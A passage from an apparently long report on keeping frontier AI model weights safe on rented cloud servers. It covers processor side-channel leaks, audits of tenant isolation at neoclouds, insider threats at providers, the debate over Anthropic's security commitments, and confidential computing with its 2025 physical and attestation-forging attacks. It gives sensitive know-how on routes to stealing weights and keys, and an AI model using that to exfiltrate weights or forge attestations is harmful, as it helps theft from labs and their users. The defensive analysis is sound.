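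VMScape was about 30 times as fast as L1TF Reloaded, but the demonstration showed less about commercial clouds. It used standard Linux software rather than a provider's own hypervisor, and it read the memory of QEMU rather than that of another customer's virtual machine. A provider that doesn't use QEMU may not be exposed in the same way.

The researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and Linux's developers released a fix that clears the branch predictor before QEMU runs and slows the system only slightly in common cases. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) stated that existing protections could deal with the problem on its processors. The security company Kaspersky considered a real attack on modern servers unlikely, partly because AMD's memory encryption gives extra protection. But the fix goes on the host, so a lab that rents a virtual machine relies on the provider to install it.

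### Why slow leaks threaten keys more than weights

A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, while a key may be only a few hundred bytes. The table is based on weights of 500 gigabytes and a perfect leak at each experiment's speed.

| What the attacker wants | Size | At 1 byte per second (L1TF Reloaded) | At 32 bytes per second (VMScape) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private key | 256 bytes | About 4 minutes | 8 seconds |
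| A model's weights | 500 billion bytes | About 15,800 years | About 495 years |

To copy the weights in 30 days, an attacker would need to read about 193,000 bytes per second, roughly 6,000 times VMScape's speed. Labs run identical copies of a model on many servers, so an attacker could in theory reach that rate by reading a different part from each, with a virtual machine beside the model on about 6,000 servers for a month. These leaks also expose the server's main memory, while the weights of a model in use are mostly in the memory of the AI chips.

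Nobody is likely to steal weights directly at these speeds, but a key may open the storage that holds them. An attacker with such a key is no longer limited by the speed of the leak and can download 500 gigabytes in less than seven minutes over an ordinary data-center connection of 10 gigabits per second.

The key in the Google experiment wouldn't have allowed this, because it only let an attacker impersonate a website. But the attack could have read other secrets in the victim's memory, possibly including storage passwords. The lab can limit the damage by keeping such secrets off shared servers, and by setting its storage to refuse requests from unfamiliar machines even if they have the right password.

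Changing keys often would help less than the 14-hour average suggests, because most of that time went into working out how the server's memory was laid out. After that, the attacker could probably steal a new key fairly quickly.

### SemiAnalysis's tests of 25 neoclouds

At some providers, an attacker wouldn't need a flaw in the processor or even in the hypervisor. In the SemiAnalysis tests from April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues examined 32 clusters, or groups of linked servers, at 25 neoclouds. They started by checking whether software was up to date and went on to run full security audits. They looked only for wrong settings and flaws that were already public, some for more than three years.

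Some providers let tenants reach the small computers that control other servers. Others failed to separate tenants on the ordinary network or on the private network that connects AI chips. Monitoring dashboards revealed information about other tenants, and misconfigured Kubernetes settings exposed their data.

At one provider, these faults together let testers run code in another tenant's account. Tenants shared servers, and only software settings kept their programs apart. All the software on the cluster was at least two years old. The rules that should have blocked traffic between tenants didn't work, and a management program on every server was reachable from the internet. The testers saw three possible ways into other tenants' accounts and built one in an afternoon. To avoid attacking a real customer, they had the provider open a second account for them and broke into that.

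One of the real tenants on the cluster sold access to open-weight AI models. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and might have been able to change the answers. Changed answers would be especially dangerous for anyone whose coding agent runs commands without asking, because the attacker could insert harmful commands. The provider fixed the problem only after several reminders over a few months.

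vCluster, which makes the software the provider had misconfigured, confirmed this account in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). It explained that the provider had gone against the written instructions by choosing a setup meant for departments of one company. vCluster sells products for the setup it recommends instead, so it benefits from the advice, but it also worked with the provider on the repair.

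A second provider gave the testers a monitoring dashboard that showed another tenant's machine beside their own. They found that the dashboard used a key that could read the logs and metrics of every tenant. The provider had separated tenants only in what the dashboard displayed. The tenants included AI research institutions, banks, telecom companies and a national intelligence agency. The testers could see how busy each tenant's chips were, the names of its projects and how many requests its models were answering. This information would be useful to a competitor, though far less useful than the model weights.

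The private network between AI servers often uses InfiniBand, a technology that uses keys to control which machines can see each other. One provider had put the testers' machines in their own partition but had also left the default partition active. This let the testers list 532 machine names and other endpoints, including other customers'. They stopped there, so they didn't show that they could read anyone's data. This finding seems to date from November 2025, before the main round of tests. The provider's marketing team asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or reword it, and SemiAnalysis refused.

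At another provider, wrong settings let the testers see 80 machines on the network but stopped their own four from communicating with each other. The provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing it. The provider also had a single key that gave full control of every server in the cluster.

The tests also showed why a hypervisor helps. Many providers run customers' programs in containers, which separate programs less strictly than virtual machines do because containers share an operating system. At several providers, the testers broke out of a container through a flaw in Nvidia's software that had been public since 2025. They took over the virtual machine around the container but didn't attack the hypervisor. An attacker would have needed a second flaw to reach the rest of the server.

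These results are good evidence that serious faults exist at neoclouds, because providers confirmed their fixes in writing or the testers checked the fixes themselves. They are weaker evidence of how common the faults are, because Nanos and colleagues don't report how many of the 25 providers had each one, and they name few providers. They do name Azure, which did well on most version checks but had an outdated Nvidia driver in an environment they tested. The sample may also be unusual, since it includes only companies willing to lend SemiAnalysis a cluster.

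SemiAnalysis has an interest in alarming results because it sells research on the AI industry, publishes ratings of cloud providers, and uses the article to promote its free audit tool. A list of provider names and results would be more useful than the headline to a reader choosing a provider.

### What bare metal removes and what it leaves

On a bare-metal server, the lab is the only customer, so no other customer can escape onto it from a neighboring virtual machine or read the lab's secrets through a shared processor. A reserved server, the kind the Amsterdam group rented, is a middle option that removes the other customers but keeps the provider's hypervisor.

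| Source of danger | Shared server | Reserved server with the provider's hypervisor | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbor's virtual machine | Yes | No | No |
| The provider's hypervisor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes a previous tenant made to the hardware's software | Less likely, because the hypervisor limits access | Less likely, for the same reason | Yes, unless the provider reinstalls it |
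| The provider's management controllers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other tenants on the network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Labs also have a practical reason to want bare metal, since they can tune the operating system and drivers for their own work. But a bare-metal tenant has full control of the server, including parts that a hypervisor would normally hide, so the next tenant depends more on how well the provider cleans the server between customers.

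Each server has a **management controller**, a small separate computer that works regardless of which operating system the lab installs. The provider needs it to repair machines remotely, so the lab can't simply ask for its removal. If the provider leaves the controllers' network open to tenants, as some did in the SemiAnalysis tests, another customer may be able to reach the lab's server through the controller, below the operating system.

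Network cards can also be a weak point. Many providers use the processor inside Nvidia's BlueField cards to run the rules that keep tenants' traffic apart. By default, whoever administers the server can control the card. This suits a server whose owner is also its user, but on bare metal the administrator is the tenant whom the rules are meant to contain. That tenant might be able to change the rules, or install altered software that stays on the card for the next customer. Nvidia offers a stricter mode that blocks access from the server. In an early check of a handful of providers, Nanos and colleagues found at least one server where this access was open.

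The shared network between AI chips may put model weights at greater risk than a shared processor does. Jain and colleagues describe an earlier attack, TunnelS, in which a machine that wasn't running the model copied the AI chips' memory at high speed when the connection was idle, while the model kept answering requests normally. The attacker needs to control the drivers on a machine with access to the same hardware, which a well-separated network should prevent. But an attack like this isn't limited to a few bytes per second, so it could copy an entire model.

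Jain and colleagues propose scrambling how the weights are arranged in the chips' memory, so that a thief who copies the raw data can't easily reconstruct the model. A lab could do this itself on rented machines. Jain and colleagues say this would make theft harder, not impossible, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who controlled the lab's own operating system.

Reused servers are mostly a problem for customers who rent for short periods. A large lab that leases a new data center for several years has no previous tenants and few or no other customers on its network. A start-up that rents servers for a week may receive machines that dozens of customers have controlled. It can ask the provider to reinstall the software on the servers, controllers and network cards between customers, but it will usually have to trust that the provider did so.

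A lab on bare metal also loses the extra barrier that stopped the container escapes in the SemiAnalysis tests. It can restore that barrier by running its own hypervisor, for example to isolate code written by AI agents. The lab would then have to find and fix the hypervisor's flaws itself, but it wouldn't have to wait for a provider. When Januscape became public in July 2026, a lab running its own KVM could have turned off nested virtualization that day.

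## Provider staff who can reach a lab's machines

Bare metal removes the provider's hypervisor, but the provider's staff still repair the servers and run the network and control plane. A provider insider is an employee or contractor of the provider who can reach the systems that run the lab's work. Examples include a technician who replaces a failed drive and an engineer who can copy a customer's disk with a command.

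### Four kinds of provider insider

Some insiders act alone, out of curiosity or for a bribe. They have only the access their job gives them, and they must hide what they do from colleagues. The provider wants to catch them as much as the lab does, because it would lose customers over a theft.

An employee who secretly works for a state has the same access, but an intelligence agency can supply attack tools, wait years for the right moment or threaten the employee's family. The provider still wants to catch this person but will find it harder.

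If an executive at the provider orders the theft, the colleagues who would normally notice a thief may be helping, and the people who keep the access logs work for the same company.

A government can also force a provider to hand over a customer's data. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, American authorities can demand data that a US provider controls even if it is stored in another country, and a court can forbid the provider from telling the customer. This matters most to labs outside the United States, because the authorities could usually send the same order directly to an American lab. That lab would then know about the order and could contest it.

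### Habryka's argument about Anthropic

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic had promised more protection from its cloud providers than it could deliver. The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. At the time, the policy required a set of protections named AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for models that might help people make weapons such as biological ones. Habryka's argument had five steps:

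1. Anthropic promised to protect these models' weights from corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. The weights are in many ordinary data centers belonging to those three companies.
3. A senior executive at any of them could give an espionage team physical access to the servers.
4. A competent team with physical access could copy the weights.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its promise.

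Habryka didn't think Anthropic had been especially reckless, and had long considered its security promises unrealistically ambitious. He objected to the gap between its promises and its practice because he wanted people to know how far they could rely on such policies.

Two Anthropic employees, Jason Clinton and Holden Karnofsky, replied under the post. Clinton was the company's deputy chief information security officer, and Karnofsky had earlier co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Both knew more than Habryka about Anthropic's arrangements, but they were also defending their employer.

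### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) repeats the promise that the company would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." Its list of those attackers included corporate espionage teams and internal employees. The list left out about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build attacks on unknown flaws, as well as state programs that target Anthropic specifically.

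Habryka didn't think the big cloud companies were among those ten groups, because a company that owns the building where the machines are kept doesn't need a new kind of attack. He also thought that if Amazon and Google counted, too many other organizations would count for the number to stay near ten.

Karnofsky relied on a different exclusion. Anthropic's policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until May 14, 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders." It defined these as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic (2026) describes the amendment as a minor revision. Karnofsky said that the change put Habryka's scenario outside the policy and that Anthropic had therefore not broken a promise.

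### Who counts as an insider

Karnofsky's reply works only if an executive at Amazon or Google can be an Anthropic insider. He searched for "insider risk" and found a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that covers anyone with authorized access to an organization's resources, including contractors and vendors. Habryka thought that "insider" in the policy meant Anthropic's employees and at most its contractors. Otherwise, he argued, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive and still comply, because the executive would then be an insider.

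Habryka's reading fits the text better. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees." The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" as one reason for the exclusion. Anthropic also dealt with partners separately, under a heading for third-party environments, and listed attacks on cloud providers as a supply-chain threat.

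But Karnofsky reasonably pointed out that ASL-3 was mainly meant to keep dangerous models away from terrorists acting alone or in small groups. A theft by Google would be a serious crime but would do little to help such people. He agreed to push for clearer wording in the policy's next version.

The two also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered, though neither had an actual count. Habryka estimated that it covered 2,000 to 3,000 people on Karnofsky's reading, counting everyone who could reach the machines. He and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky counted only people with permission to access the weights themselves. He doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had that permission, and thought most of the people covered worked at Anthropic.

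Karnofsky said he had always associated sophisticated insiders with permission to access the weights, and couldn't find out why the policy referred to "systems" instead. On his narrower reading, a technician who can open a server without that permission is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise still covers theft by that technician. Habryka pointed out that this made his own original argument relevant again. Karnofsky replied that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was well protected against such people, but that he wasn't the one making that judgment and didn't know all the details.

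### Equal protection in every data center

Clinton said that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it ran its models, including at cloud providers, but that he couldn't discuss specific partners. Anthropic had already said that partners must use equivalent controls, including defenses against insiders, audit logs and approval of access to model deployments.

Habryka asked by email whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with a senior executive's support. Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 exclusion addressed the concern. Clinton's original statement may well be true, but it doesn't answer Habryka's argument. A provider could have every required control in place and still steal the weights if Anthropic designed those controls for attackers other than the provider's executives.

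Habryka had inferred the weights' locations from the many Amazon and Google regions that offered Claude. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as outlets for Claude Opus 4.6, which needed ASL-3 protections. This is good but indirect evidence that the weights are on those companies' machines, because a platform can sell access to a model that runs somewhere else. Anthropic also offers a government version of Claude on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user has a security clearance. Habryka was concerned about the ordinary data centers, where he doubted that Anthropic could watch the cameras or get trustworthy entry logs.

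### Whether physical access is enough

Another participant in the discussion objected that physical access to a server doesn't necessarily let someone read its data. Amazon says it designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can sign in to them or read customers' data in memory. In 2023, Amazon commissioned the security firm NCC Group to review the design, and the firm found no gaps. The review assessed the architecture but didn't test whether a team with its own tools could break into a server.

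Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. He noted that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centers would need to resist physical attacks, and took this as a sign that current data centers fell short.

The Nitro design protects well against a bribed engineer, who would otherwise only have to type a command to get access. It offers less protection against an executive, who could have a server moved to a workshop or order the engineers who maintain the design to change it.

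### Whether an executive would order a theft

Karnofsky doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. Habryka thought it about 50% likely that at least one of the three companies had a team that could do it. He gave about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year. He compared the likely scandal to the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which was enormous but still happened.

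These figures are one person's guesses. If the chance stayed at 6% a year, the chance of at least one attempt in five years would be about 27%. No attempt has come to light in the year since Habryka wrote, but this is very weak evidence against his estimate. He gave a 94% chance that nobody would try, and a successful thief would have kept quiet.

The cloud companies have good reasons not to steal their customers' model weights. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and all three cloud companies earn large sums from renting out machines. If one of them stole weights and the customer could prove it, every other customer would have a reason to leave.

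However, the reward for stealing a model has probably grown since the exchange. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Because only Anthropic's staff can use it, a rival can't pay for access and study its answers, as it can with Anthropic's public models.

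### What Anthropic has said since

Habryka suggested that Anthropic fix the policy by explicitly excluding the major cloud providers, replacing the word "insider," or defining it clearly. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 but did none of these directly.

Version 3.0 no longer contains the list of attackers. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, and separately recommends what the whole industry should do as AI becomes more capable. It doesn't commit to following those recommendations on its own. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that even malicious "employees and other insiders" with the highest level of access should not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. That phrase could include a provider's staff, but the examples are a company's own employees and contractors, up to its chief executive.

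For the same level of AI, Anthropic recommends security against the strongest likely attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies within such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in July, keeps this exemption. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, Anthropic would have roughly the exclusion that Habryka proposed. But nobody has set one up yet, and a company's promise would not stop a bribed employee.

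Anthropic now makes its more specific statements in its risk reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. In February, it said that it protected ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers, including corporate spies, and against unsophisticated insiders. It again excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it defined by their access to "systems that process model weights," the wording that Karnofsky had been unable to explain. It is still unclear whether a Google technician would count as a sophisticated insider.

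The February report also describes ten security controls. Most of them restrict Anthropic's own staff or someone who has stolen their credentials. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, and only devices that Anthropic manages can sign in to the systems that hold them. But a provider's technician doesn't need to sign in through Anthropic. Another control limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, so copying a model of several terabytes would be slow and attract attention. This could stop a thief who uses the network, but not one who carries out a drive. Anthropic removed some details from the public version, so it may have other defenses against provider staff.

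Anthropic published its second risk report in August. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the exclusions were the same, and Anthropic believed no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Anthropic also expected protecting weights to get harder, partly because it was adding computing capacity from providers "at uneven security maturity." It listed ten controls again and withheld caveats about six of them, without identifying which six.

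Clinton's assurance that Anthropic makes no exceptions and the remark about uneven providers can both be true, since a lab can set one standard for all its providers that some meet better than others. But the remark is more informative, because it suggests that the safety of a model's weights depends partly on which data center holds the copy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic was still using only ASL-3 precautions even though the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad.

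### How Google DeepMind's framework differs

Instead of listing attackers, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches each dangerous capability to a security level on a scale from RAND, a US research institute. It recommends about level 2 for models that could help with biological weapons, and about level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Level 2 covers professional but opportunistic attackers, and level 3 adds organized criminals and insiders.

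RAND's scale wouldn't have settled the argument between Habryka and Karnofsky. A participant in their discussion searched RAND's report and found that it gave "company employees" as an example of insiders, which suggests that others could count too. But the participant noted that nearly all of the report's discussions of insider threats mentioned only employees.

Provider staff are less of a concern for Google DeepMind, because it runs its models mainly in Google's own data centers. Google employs both the researchers and most of the people who run the machines, and its executives have no need to steal a model the company already owns. Employees who take bribes or work for a state are still a risk.

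### Microsoft's engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft met this rule with "digital escorts," workers in the United States with security clearances. The engineers in China described the work and supplied the commands, and the escorts entered them into the department's systems.

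The escorts were supposed to prevent sabotage and spying, but many had much less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. Some told ProPublica they couldn't judge whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said the engineers had no direct access to customers' data and that it had told the government about the arrangement. But several current and former officials said they had never heard of it. Within days of the report, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for this work.

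This case is strong evidence that a cloud provider's staff can have the opportunity to steal data or plant harmful code, though ProPublica did not report that any of the engineers had done either. The Defense Department is one of the world's most powerful cloud customers and has strict rules about who may work on its systems, yet many of its own officials didn't know who was maintaining them. An AI lab with an ordinary commercial contract may know even less. The case does not show that engineers in China, or anyone else abroad, can reach the servers that hold an AI lab's weights.

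### The conviction of Linwei Ding

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account, starting in May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and a network card for its AI data centers. Ding was secretly working with two technology companies in China at the time, one of which he had founded.

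Ding pasted material from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. According to prosecutors, he also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building in the United States while Ding was in China. Google didn't discover the thefts until late 2023.

The case shows that a cloud provider's employee may want both to make money and to help a foreign state, and that a large, skilled provider can take more than a year to notice the theft. The stolen files also described the kind of machines that Google rents to Anthropic and others, so they might help someone plan an attack on a customer.

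But Ding stole his employer's secrets, which he could open as part of his job. Nothing in the case suggests that he could have opened a customer's files. He also took documents, which are tiny compared with a model's weights, and his method wouldn't work for several terabytes of data. No cloud provider's employee is publicly known to have stolen a frontier lab's weights.

In a smaller incident at Anthropic in April 2026, contractors at companies that label training data used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the key let them use Anthropic's models for about two weeks, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors misused a position that Anthropic's supplier had given them, but they didn't work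 for a cloud provider or reach any model weights.

### Approvals, second people and access logs

Large providers use several safeguards to limit what their own staff can do. With **just-in-time approval**, nobody has permanent access to customers' systems. An engineer who needs to fix a fault requests access to a particular system and gives a reason, and the access expires after a set time. Under a **two-person rule**, someone else must approve the request or watch the work. Anthropic combines the two for its own employees, who must use a physical security key, give a justification and get another person's approval before accessing model weights.

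Some providers let the customer be the second person who approves access. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google's Access Approval send certain access requests from support staff to the customer, who can refuse. Google also offers access logs, which show a customer when Google's staff viewed its data and why. But both companies can skip the customer's approval in some emergencies and when the law requires them to hand over data, so the services offer little protection against a government's demand.

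| Safeguard | Effect on a dishonest employee | How an executive could get around it | What the lab can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just-in-time approval | Takes away permanent access | Tell staff to approve the request | Only the requests the provider shows it |
| Two-person rule | Makes the thief find an accomplice or fool a colleague | Give both people the same order | Little, unless the lab supplies the second person |
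| Access logs for the customer | May reveal a theft afterwards | Have staff leave entries out | Whether visits it knows about appear |
| No way for staff to sign in | Blocks theft by ordinary commands | Have engineers change the design or open the server | Little, unless the hardware can prove what it is running |

The escort program was a form of two-person rule, and its main weakness was that the second person often didn't understand the first person's work. A lab that approves a provider's requests could have the same problem. If a support engineer asks to run a diagnostic program on a server, the lab's staff may be unable to tell what it does, and refusing may leave the server broken.

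The reliability of logs depends on the provider's honesty as well as its competence. Logs normally record what staff do through the provider's software, so a technician who removes a drive may appear only in the building's entry records. Habryka argued that even if Anthropic could see those records, it couldn't confirm that they were accurate or that the cameras covered the right machines.

Outside auditors can see more than a customer can. They can interview staff and compare a sample of access requests with the approvals. These checks should catch a provider that has become careless, but the provider usually hires the auditor, and checking only a sample could easily miss one theft that managers had worked to hide.

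A lab can also run its own tests. It can request a repair and check whether the engineer's visit appears in the log. If it does, the provider at least records routine work. The lab could also put a fake password on a rented server and set its own systems to raise an alarm if anyone uses it. In 2024 Anthropic said it planned to use decoys, including fake model weights, to detect intruders. The fake password would work without the provider's help and might expose a curious employee, but a thief who copied only the real weights would not set off the alarm.

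## Encryption meant to keep the host out

Labs can encrypt a model's weights on disk (encryption at rest) and as they cross a network (encryption in transit). But neither protects the weights while the model is running, because the chips have to read them unencrypted.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), describes a design for running a model on a machine whose owner the lab doesn't trust. The two companies explain that producing an answer requires full access to the weights, the user's question and the answer itself. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, but they consider it too immature for large models, so the server has to decrypt the weights.

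### What customer-held keys protect

In the earlier example of a copied disk, an intruder with authority over the provider's control plane got around the encryption by changing the key's permissions. That worked because the provider ran the key service. If the lab keeps the key on its own hardware, outside the provider's cloud, the intruder can still copy the disk but can't decrypt it. A provider that receives a government order for the lab's stored files could also hand over only encrypted data.

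Encrypting the weights with a key the lab controls protects them only until the model starts. The lab then has to let the server decrypt them, and they stay readable in memory while the model runs. Anyone who controls the hypervisor can copy them. The lab can refuse to release the key again, but that doesn't remove weights the server has already loaded.

Cloud providers also sell a weaker option, keys that the customer manages but the provider stores. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker who took over a lab's administrator account at Amazon could change the key's permissions. The provider could change them without using the lab's account.

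A lab that runs its own key service avoids these problems, but it has to build the service securely, which is difficult, and connect it to the rented servers over an outside network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging every decryption and, for especially risky models, keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. A thief could still store the encrypted files for years, hoping that the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

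### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to protect data in memory too. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the hypervisor shouldn't be able to read. On recent Intel and AMD server processors, this area can be an entire virtual machine. Microsoft uses machines of this kind for its consumer signing service. Suppose a lab wants to load a model onto one:

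1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the hardware. The hypervisor sees only scrambled data.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware measures its software by running the code through a hash function. Any change to the code gives a different result.
3. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement that contains the measurement and a new public key created inside the enclave.
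4. The lab's key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with those the lab has approved. If they match, it encrypts the weight key with the enclave's public key and sends it.
5. Only the enclave can open the reply. It uses the weight key to decrypt the weights in protected memory, and the model starts.

If someone at the provider added a line of code to copy the weights, the measurement would change and the key service would not send the key. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, describes a similar arrangement in which the model's owner keeps the keys in its own hardware security modules. The owner's control of the keys matters because a provider that ran the key service could send the key to any machine, whatever the attestation showed.

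### The program inside the enclave

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it's safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore keep the program in their design small and general. It fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs the model, and it can communicate with the outside only through one fixed channel. It contains no secrets of its own, so the lab and the provider can both read its source code.

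Reading the source code isn't quite enough, because whoever builds the program could add hidden code. One solution is for each side to build the program separately and check that the results are identical. This requires a build process that produces exactly the same output every time.

A lab can still make mistakes that undo the protection. Enclaves often have a debug mode that lets engineers watch the program run. If the key service accepts an enclave in that mode, an attacker on the host can watch too. The lab might also replace a flawed version of the program but forget to remove the old version's measurement from the approved list. An attacker could then start the old version, get the key and exploit the flaw. The lab is responsible for these risks because it can inspect and correct its key service, but it inherits the risk of flaws in the processor, the hypervisor and the AI chip.

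In the strictest version of the design, the enclave itself creates the key that encrypts the model weights and never releases it. RAND's two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand state attackers, effectively require this. This is awkward in practice because some enclaves have no permanent storage and would have to run without interruption to keep the key.

### Which AI chips support it

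Protecting the main processor isn't enough, because the AI chips do most of the computation. A lab can attach an ordinary AI chip to the processor's enclave, but the weights then travel between the two unencrypted, so a chip with its own protected mode is safer.

Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell chips have a confidential computing mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works with an Intel processor. The hardware encrypts the links between the processor and the AI chip and between AI chips. Intel's and Nvidia's hardware each produce an attestation, and the AI chip releases the session keys only after both pass.

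Gekker and colleagues also list AMD's MI300 and Amazon's Trainium as hardware available for confidential computing. They don't mention Google's TPUs, which Anthropic also uses, but their list may be incomplete.

Even on Nvidia's chips, the largest protected area covers only one rack of the Vera Rubin NVL72 system, according to Jain and colleagues. Traffic between racks leaves that area, and a single unprotected machine in a group breaks the guarantee of protection for the whole group. The weights also remain unencrypted in the AI chip's memory, because decrypting them at every step would slow the model too much. The chip stops unauthorized software from reading that memory, but someone who probes the hardware might still be able to read it.

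Jain and colleagues cite studies that found confidential computing slowed models by roughly 10–20%, and they say most models run without it. For a lab that spends billions of dollars a year on computing, a slowdown of that size is a large expense.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on protected processors. Each requires someone to open the server and attach a small device to its memory.

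| Attack | Servers affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Older Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Secrets from protected memory |
| WireTap | Older Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Newer Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Encryption keys and attestation keys |

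TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto et al.) took some of the attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The lab's key service receives a valid signature and an approved measurement, so it sends the weight key to a machine whose memory the attacker can read. The intruders who breached Microsoft in 2023 exploited the same kind of weakness when they signed their own tokens with a real key.

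SecurityWeek reported that the researchers also used the stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protection and run AI work unprotected. Nvidia's chips are exposed to attacks on other companies' processors because their protection partly relies on those processors. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell depends on the main processor's enclave to isolate memory and verify code.

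Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks are out of scope for their products. For that reason, AMD doesn't plan any mitigations, according to its announcement *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier statement of its position.

That position is reasonable for many customers, because confidential computing still makes theft much harder for another tenant, a hacker who has broken into the hypervisor or a bribed engineer who works remotely. But the exclusion leaves out the attacker in Habryka's argument, an executive of the company that runs the building. Provider technicians open servers as part of their job, so a technician with a device in a pocket might not attract attention.

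According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make it economically or logically unviable for a machine's operator to read protected data. A device costing less than $1,000 isn't much of an economic obstacle when a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

Better hardware is probably years away. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only a change to the processor can fix. Intel once sold a consumer version with stronger encryption that resisted this kind of attack, but discontinued it partly because it reduced performance. RAND recommends enclaves that resist physical attack for the two highest security levels, a standard that current commercial hardware doesn't meet.

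### Trust moves to the chip maker

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. This helps a lab because a dishonest provider can no longer read the weights with an ordinary command. But the lab now depends on the chip maker's signing keys, which it can't inspect or replace. If the maker lost control of those keys, the lab couldn't tell a real attestation from a forged one.

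A lab may rely on the same company to make its chips and to verify that they are genuine. The Canadian AI lab Cohere sells a product for encrypted AI requests that uses an Intel service to check attestations, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. When the product runs on Intel processors, Intel is therefore verifying its own hardware.

Encryption shifts much less trust away from the host on Amazon's own hardware, because Amazon designs the Nitro servers and Trainium chips, runs the data centers and controls the keys behind Nitro's attestations. The same would be true of Google's TPUs in Google's data centers. Anthropic relies heavily on both companies' chips, so for much of its computing, the host and the chip maker are the same company.

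Each AMD processor contains a secret root value and derives from it a different signing key for each version of its firmware, so all of these keys depend on one secret. In simplified form, the processor runs the root value through a one-way hash function 245 times for version 10 and 244 times for version 11. Anyone with version 11's result can hash it once more to get version 10's, but nobody can work backwards from 10 to 11. An attacker who breaks into old firmware therefore shouldn't be able to sign as a newer version.

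Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root value from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with this design. They could then forge attestations for any version, including fully updated ones. The attack uses only software, so AMD's exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover it. The attacker needs full control of the host, which a provider already has.

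Shen and Qin reported the two parts of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan processors, so their work isn't evidence that AMD's later processors have the same flaw. A lab can configure its key service to reject Milan processors, but it could not have discovered the problem from the attestations, which would have appeared valid.

### The SL5 draft's weight enclaves

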